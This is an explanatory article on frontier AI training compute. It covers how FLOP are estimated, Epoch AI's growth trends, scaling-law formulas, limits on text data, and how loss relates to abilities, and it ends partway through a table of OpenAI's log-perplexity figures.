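# Compute requirements for frontier AI: how far training compute has grown, and whether general intelligence needs another jump

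## What training compute is and what the question asks

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers do to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The training compute of the largest language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI. The models became far more capable over the same years. Experts disagree about whether AI as general as human intelligence would require another increase that steep, partly because they mean different things by general intelligence.

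### What happens when a developer trains a model

A language model is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has about 175 billion of them. Text enters the formula as tokens, which are short chunks of characters. In Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024, a token of English averages just under four characters.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The computer measures the prediction's error (the loss) and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as the most compute-intensive stage, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training,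 developers then show the model worked examples of the behaviour they want, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

Inference is the use of a model after it has been trained. It also uses compute, and uses more in recent "reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at inference. So pretraining compute alone now explains less of how good a system is than it did in 2020.

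### The rule of six

A simple formula gives the compute of a pretraining run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the figure of 6 FLOP per parameter per token as follows. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The computer then works backward from the error to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter, twice as many as the forward pass, because at every layer the computer has to calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the layer's inputs.

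GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, uses the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and gets 3.14 × 10²³.

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. This makes little difference for models of GPT-3's generation; the GPT-3 paper puts attention at less than 10% of the total. But attention's share grows with the length of text the model takes in at once. Under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds about 4% to the arithmetic for the largest Llama 3 model at 8,192 tokens and about two thirds at 131,072, a length Meta used for part of its pretraining.

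"Mixture-of-experts" models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the rule should count only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it this way to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion tokens, that comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would overstate the figure thirtyfold.

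A model's size alone is an unreliable guide to how much compute its training took. The same paper lists Qwen3-1.7B, a Chinese model small enough for a laptop, which has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But it trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's.

### The same total from the hardware

Someone who knows nothing about a model's design can still estimate its training compute from the machines:

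training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its advertised speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the institute's database of models, gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large runs.

GPT-3 did worse than that. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) puts the run at 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days, or about 1.28 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and managed 24.6 trillion, a utilisation of about 20%:

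10,000 × 125 trillion × 0.197 × 1.28 million ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The paper calculated the number of days from the measured speed and the total, both of which OpenAI supplied. The match therefore shows how the two methods fit together, but doesn't independently confirm the total.

Meta disclosed more about its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips running at about 400 trillion FLOP per second each, or 41% of their peak. With all the chips running at that speed, training would take 67 days without interruption. By the rule of six, the budget covers 15.6 trillion tokens, close to the 16.55 trillion that Meta's formula recommended for a model of almost this size.

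Writers use "FLOPS" for both an amount of arithmetic and a speed, which commonly causes confusion. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Older papers often give training compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days.

These figures normally cover only the run that produced the final model, not failed attempts or preliminary experiments, which companies rarely report. Epoch AI's database also records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. When a company publishes neither the model's size nor its hardware, the estimate is very uncertain. For entries that Epoch AI grades "speculative", including GPT-4, the true figure could be about 30 times higher or lower. Small differences between undisclosed models therefore mean little, although a hundredfold difference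 is usually meaningful.

### Orders of magnitude and effective compute

For that reason, people in the field tend to describe compute in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of a hundred. Llama 3's largest model took about 120 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, or a little over two orders of magnitude more.

Raw FLOP counts leave out improvements in methods and data, which let developers get more capability from the same compute. Effective compute is an attempt to capture both these improvements and the growth in raw compute in one number. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early version by comparing the compute used to train 2018 models with the compute it would have taken to scale up 2012 models until they were as good. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea with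 a curve of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left because the same capability takes less compute, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by that gain.

Suppose a model needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a new method makes it possible to reach the same score with a quarter of the compute, an efficiency gain of 4. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method uses ten times the original physical compute, an increase of one order of magnitude. Its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is forty times the original, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude more.

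Real cases are less simple than this example. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute always depends on a chosen measure of performance, and that a method that saves a factor of four on one test may save much less on another. The gain can also depend on scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that saves a factor of two in a tiny model and a factor of ten in an enormous one, so no single multiplier describes it. *GATE* still uses effective compute as a workable simplification, as do planners at large AI companies.

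### What counts as general intelligence

There is no agreed finishing line. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, collected the definitions that forecasters use. These are the ones that matter most for estimates of compute:

| Term | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Perform most economically valuable work at or above human level |
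| High-level machine intelligence, looser wording | Carry out most human professions as well as a typical person |
| High-level machine intelligence, stricter wording | Outperform humans at every task |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Cognitive capability equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory |
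| Transformative AI | Change the economy or society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI has advanced so much since then that neither date deserves much weight now, but the 69-year gap is still informative. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of it to full automation requiring deployment in the economy as well as capability. Some of it may be respondents' inconsistency, since they also report that rewording a question about the same target can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

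The compute estimate also depends on the definition used. A system can do "most" work while remaining bad at some things, but whether it can do "every task" depends on its weakest ability. If that ability is weak for a reason that bigger training runs don't fix (long-term memory is one candidate), no amount of training compute would be enough, and a compute estimate would be meaningless. A standard that includes manual work also depends on robots. Transformative AI also depends on adoption, which can be slow. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector.

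General intelligence here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled human can. This standard is stricter than doing the work of most professions at a typical person's level, but it doesn't require beating the best expert in each field. It excludes manual labour, and a system would meet it as soon as it could do the work, even if no one had used it yet.

### How big "another exponential jump" is

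Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, based on the trend for the five largest models at any time. The growth is smaller when comparing individual models. Grok 4, from xAI, is the largest training run Epoch AI lists, and it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. The two figures differ partly because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, with ten times as many parameters as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token. There may also be larger runs that nobody outside the companies knows about.

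Another jump of the same kind would therefore multiply training compute by roughly 1,000 to 10,000. Starting from Grok 4, that means runs of 5 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which would take four to six years to reach if compute grows fivefold a year.

Asking whether general intelligence needs such a jump runs together four questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others.

1. Did compute cause the past progress? Compute, data, methods and spending all rose together, so the fact that bigger models were better doesn't show how much of the improvement came from their size. There is a trap in the data as well. For some secretive models, Epoch AI infers the training compute from test scores, and it warns that studies of how compute affects scores must leave those estimates out.

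2. How much compute would general intelligence take? The figure could lie inside the next jump or far beyond it. It could also lie below what companies have already spent, in which case the missing ingredient is a method.

3. Can the industry supply that much? This is a matter of chips, electricity and money, and it would remain one even if everybody agreed on the amount. At the speed Meta got out of its H100s, a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasting 100 days would occupy about 145 million of them. Faster chips would bring the number down.

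4. Can anything substitute for compute? A 10,000-fold jump in effective compute doesn't require 10,000 times the arithmetic. A hundred times more FLOP and a hundredfold gain in efficiency would do it, if such gains are available and hold up at that scale. AI systems that do AI research might find them sooner than people would, but their experiments need chips too.

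## How fast training compute has grown

### Early measurements

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about 11.5-fold growth per year. Its chart ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system that took 300,000 times as much compute. If compute had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, it would have grown only about sevenfold over the same period.

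Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth this fast would soon become unaffordable. The figure also depended on which systems OpenAI picked. According to the original caption, which the research group AI Impacts reproduced, OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. AlphaGo Zero was an unusual endpoint because most of its compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Epoch AI later found that including just AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

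*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Epoch AI researchers, divides the growth of training compute into three eras. In the first, before 2010, compute grew much more slowly than it has since. The second began with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and compute grew about fourfold a year. The third began around 2016 with a group of unusually large models, whose compute grew more slowly than in the second era. For the paper, the researchers built the first version of the database that Epoch AI now publishes as *Data on AI Models*.

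### The current estimate

The growth rate depends a good deal on which models are in the sample. In 2024 Epoch AI went back over the question with three times as much data and got these results:

| Sample | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models of all kinds | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) |
| Ten largest models at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) |
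| Ten largest models, without the two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) |

The 9.5× growth is mostly language models catching up. They started out small and reached the size of the largest AI systems around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 appeared. After that, they grew at roughly the same pace as other frontier systems.

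The slowdown around 2018 is harder to explain. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI isn't confident in this account, and the date of the slowdown depends on how the curve is fitted.

Epoch AI also checked whether growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3 matches the training compute of later models. From GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, fourfold growth gives 10²⁵ by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, the two rates give 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵.

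The data behind the rates already included both models, so this wasn't a true forecast. A forecaster in June 2020 would have seen growth of 3.2× a year among notable models and 6.9× among the largest ones. Extending those two rates to March 2023 gives about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4's training compute falls between these estimates, but they differ by more than a factor of eight.

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for language models that ranked among the five largest has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4× to 6× a year, and the difference compounds. Over 5.7 years, compute would grow by a factor of about 2,800 at 4× a year, 10,000 at 5× and 28,000 at 6×.

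### Estimating runs that companies don't disclose

Most developers of the largest models no longer publish their training compute, so figures for its growth depend heavily on Epoch AI's estimates. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's database, lists four ways to estimate a model's training compute when its developer reports no total: by counting operations, or from hardware, cost or benchmark scores.

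Epoch AI prefers to count operations, using the rule of six or a fuller version of it, when it knows a model's size and training data. The hardware method requires a guess at utilisation, but the usual range of 30–50% adds little error. Other missing details can add more. The developers of MedBERT, a small medical language model, reported a week of training on one V100 chip but not the numerical precision, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. For GPT-4, the training time and hardware come from second-hand reports.

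The cost method works backward from a budget:

training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If the cost was $30 million, it would pay for 15 million H100-hours at $2 an hour. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ because "a few tens of millions" is imprecise.

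When even a model's training cost is secret, Epoch AI estimates its compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. The final estimate is the median across tests. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the true figures for models it did know and trying to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴. The method overestimates compute for models that get unusually good results from their compute. It also fails for reasoning models, because part of their score comes from compute used while answering.

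Epoch AI's three confidence labels reflect these differences. The 90% interval extends by a factor of about 3 in either direction for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one, and 31 for a "speculative" one.

Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, differ about fourfold depending on the method. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from test scores. For a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the middle of those ranges gives about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and even the low end is nearly double the score-based figure. The hardware-based figure is probably closer to the truth because satellite images of the data centre support it.

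Errors like these affect the estimated growth rate less than the estimate for any single model, because they largely cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low. They wouldn't cancel if the recent estimates were all biased in the same direction. If Epoch AI had overestimated the compute of every recent model threefold and of none of the early ones, true growth over 5.7 years would be about 4.1× a year instead of 5×.

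### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A developer can raise training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or switching to faster ones. OpenAI did all three between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-3 took 10,000 V100s about 15 days. GPT-4.5 took about 63,000 H100s 122 days, based on the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. That is about six times as many chips, each with about eight times the peak speed, running for about eight times as long. Together these multiply compute by about 400. If utilisation also doubled, from 20% to an assumed 40%, compute grew more than 800-fold.

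Epoch AI measured each component across the ten largest models at any time since 2018:

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 |

The product of the first three growth rates is 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 ≈ 3.65, below the directly measured 4.17. The gap comes mainly from missing data. Developers may disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse, so each row draws on a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models for which it had all three numbers, their product grew 4.27× a year, statistically indistinguishable from the direct measurement. Utilisation may also contribute, since it grew about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with data, and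 including it would raise the product to about 4.0.

All of these figures are lower than 5× because they cover every kind of AI model and start in 2018, before language models had caught up with the frontier.

On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, extra chips account for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. Some of the gain in chip speed came from lower precision, because chips do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer digits. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP whatever its precision, so a FLOP in a recent run may be less precise than one in an older run.

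Longer runs are the hardest of the three sources of growth to repeat. If run length had stayed constant, compute would have grown about 2.7× a year. A developer that trains for longer has to wait longer before it can use newer methods. Partly for this reason, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that growth would slow to about 3.5× a year. Redwood reached the same number by multiplying growth in spending (2.6×) by growth in compute per dollar (1.35×).

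Epoch AI's newer figures have training costs growing 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49× a year. Multiplying them gives compute growth of 5.2× a year, which differs from the earlier result and is close to the main trend. This is only weak evidence for the trend, because the performance figure covers only the years since 2023 and Epoch AI often calculates a run's cost from its estimated compute.

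### The largest run so far

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still had the largest training run in Epoch AI's records in September 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. It based these estimates on what xAI disclosed about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much the company scaled up, which it drew from public statements that were often vague.

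Dividing Grok 4's estimated training FLOP by its estimated chip-hours gives 565 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. That is 57% of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision, above the typical 30–50%. Either xAI did some of the work at lower precision, where the chip is faster, or one of the estimates is off. Grok 4 also used only slightly more training compute than Grok 3, if Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 is right.

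If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026. The 90% interval for the growth rate gives a range of 3.5 × 10²⁷ to 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The fitted trend is probably somewhat lower, since a record-holder is normally above a line fitted to the top five models.

A run that size is physically possible. The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If its owner used the whole site for a single training run, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, at the speed per chip that Meta achieved when training Llama 3.

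It is unknown whether anyone has trained a model with more compute than Grok 4. Epoch AI's September summary listed nothing larger, even though the leading companies had released several generations of stronger models by then. Informal guesses for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, range from about 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They are based on the company's supply of chips and on assumptions about what share of them was used for one run and for how long. The highest guess is close to the 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the trend from Grok 4 would give for that month, while the lowest would mean the record hadn't risen in nine months. The public evidence for fivefold annual growth is much better up to mid-2025 than after it.

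### Why the record-holders grew more slowly than the trend

The trend's factor of about 10,000 since 2020 is more than six times the factor of 1,600 that separates GPT-3 from Grok 4.

Part of the difference comes from the length of time. Growing 10,000-fold at 5× a year takes 5.7 years, but Grok 4 came out only 5.1 years after GPT-3. Another seven months at that rate would multiply compute by about 2.7.

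The rest comes from GPT-3's unusual size for its time. A fitted trend runs through the middle of the five largest models, so measuring from a model far above the trend makes later growth look smaller. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied GPT-3's compute by about 3,700 over 5.1 years, and Grok 4 fell short of that by a factor of 2.3. Compute grew 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which is within Epoch AI's interval but near the bottom.

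The fitted trend is the better guide for forecasting the next large training run because it doesn't depend on just two models, but the direct ratio is the right way to compare GPT-3's training compute with that of a particular later system.

Training compute grew more slowly still among the best models, which are often not the largest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. At 5× a year, the largest runs would have grown more than fiftyfold in that time. OpenAI had previously raised compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on post-training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had the most compute, but evaluators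 didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

### Most research compute goes into other work

Before a final training run, developers run experiments at many scales, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the research and development compute budget at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

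The OpenAI figure is for 2024. Epoch AI started from investor documents that journalists had seen, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. Final training runs for released models, including GPT-4.5, cost roughly $500 million, or about 10% of that total. If OpenAI spread the research cost over four years instead, the total would be $7 billion and the share of final runs about 7%.

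MiniMax and Z.ai, much smaller Chinese companies, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over the periods studied, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, allowing three months between spending and release. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs drop to about 12% of MiniMax's research compute spending.

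A company behind the frontier might spend less on experiments because it can copy what has already worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

The shares are also of spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs would make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

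AI developers now have a lot of compute for experiments. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs every month. Spending on research compute can also rise while final training runs shrink. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, when GPT-5 was released. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run used less.

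## What more pretraining compute buys

A bigger pretraining run directly improves a model's ability to predict text. The improvement follows a formula closely enough that developers can forecast a model's loss before they train it. Forecasting what the model will be able to do at that loss is much harder.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and plotted their loss against size, data and compute. Each plot followed a power law, so multiplying compute by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. In their fit, loss was proportional to compute^−0.05. Ten times the compute cut the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would have taken about a million times the compute.

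"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that most of a growing compute budget should go into model size. It recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times bigger and train it on less than twice as much text. GPT-3 fits this advice, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow roughly in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam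 covering 57 subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the way the 2020 experiments lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced both results and found other causes. The 2020 team did not count the compute used by the model's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of small runs, and used the same optimiser settings at every scale. For about two years, these small technical choices led developers to build models that were too big for their data.

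### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues described their results with this formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two terms add up to the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

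Compute ties N and D together, since a run takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. On a fixed budget, a model that is 1% bigger has to train on 1% fewer tokens. This lowers the size penalty by α% and raises the data penalty by β%. The best split is the one where these changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

As the budget grows, the two penalties have to stay in this ratio, so they shrink by the same factor. If compute rises k-fold, parameters should therefore rise by k^(β/(α+β)) and tokens by k^(α/(α+β)). Putting either one back into its penalty shows how the whole reducible loss falls with compute C:

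reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI recovered most of the data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. The published coefficients matched the points poorly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, although the original paper's other two methods supported the 20 that DeepMind used. The original team later traced the error to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early.

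| | Published coefficients | Epoch AI's coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Exponent αβ/(α+β) | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10× compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 91× | 49× |
| Best model for 10²⁴ FLOP | 41 billion parameters, 4.0 trillion tokens | 96 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens |
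| Loss at 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.911 | 1.960 |
| Loss at 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.845 | 1.912 |

Halving the reducible loss takes almost twice as much compute under the published coefficients as under Epoch AI's. But Epoch AI's coefficients leave less reducible loss to remove, so going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the total loss by 0.048, compared with 0.066 under the published ones.

If compute grows fivefold a year, reducible loss halves every 2.4 years with Epoch AI's coefficients and every 2.8 years with the published ones. Another 10,000-fold increase in compute would leave 19% and 24% of today's reducible loss, respectively. These are long extrapolations, since the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The coefficients would also differ with other training data.

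There is some evidence that such extrapolations work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI fitted the curve to its own models, which is much safer than applying DeepMind's curve to another developer's models.

### The supply of text

Under the formula, more compute calls for both a bigger model and more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens, and the next jump, to between 5 × 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, would need 1,300 to 4,100 trillion.

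There probably isn't that much usable text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This estimate excludes low-quality text and already allows for training on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, and that the benefit of further passes gradually falls to zero.

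At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens is enough for a training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that size around the start of 2028. Even 1,000 trillion tokens would only be enough for 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, just short of the next jump.

The limit could come sooner, because developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They do this because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Meta's largest Llama 3 model trained on almost 40 tokens per parameter, and Trinity Large on about 1,300 per active parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens is enough for only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about where the fivefold trend stands now. Dwarkesh's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person sees and hears about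 200 million by adulthood.

A developer that ran out of text could still lower the loss by making the model bigger, which would shrink the size penalty but leave the data penalty unchanged. The two penalties are nearly equal when model size and data are in balance, so if the data were fixed from that point on, unlimited compute could remove only about half of the remaining reducible loss (51% with Epoch AI's coefficients, 45% with the published ones).

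Developers can get around this limit with data other than text written for the public web, such as private documents, video transcripts, and text generated by other models. It is hard to say in general how far synthetic text can replace human text, but it works best where a computer can check the result, as with code and mathematics. A method that learns more from each token would also raise the limit, because the stock of text limits D but not how fast the data penalty falls.

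### Loss and abilities

Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a skill such as multiplying large numbers, and a new model has a 90% probability of getting those tokens right, up from 10% for the old model. The average loss falls by only 0.0002, but for a user who needs the skill, the old model was useless and the new one is good.

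Success on a long task can rise sharply even when the reliability of each step improves smoothly. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparently sudden abilities come from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind, and that the jumps mostly disappear when researchers give partial credit.

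That helps explain the jumps but does little to forecast them. A forecaster would also need to know how reliable each step of the task must be, and at what loss a model becomes that reliable. For a familiar test, forecasters can extrapolate from small models. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. On another test in the same report, earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. If no small model can do a task at all, forecasters have nothing to extrapolate from.

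### OpenAI's measurements

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's base models (models straight after pretraining) from GPT-3.5 onward in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies normally keep these numbers secret. Pachocki released them to argue that developers should agree on limits based partly on loss, and stay within those limits until they can monitor their models better.

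The unit is log-perplexity, another name for loss. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model receives the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in the test. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%.

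| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities, not yet known |

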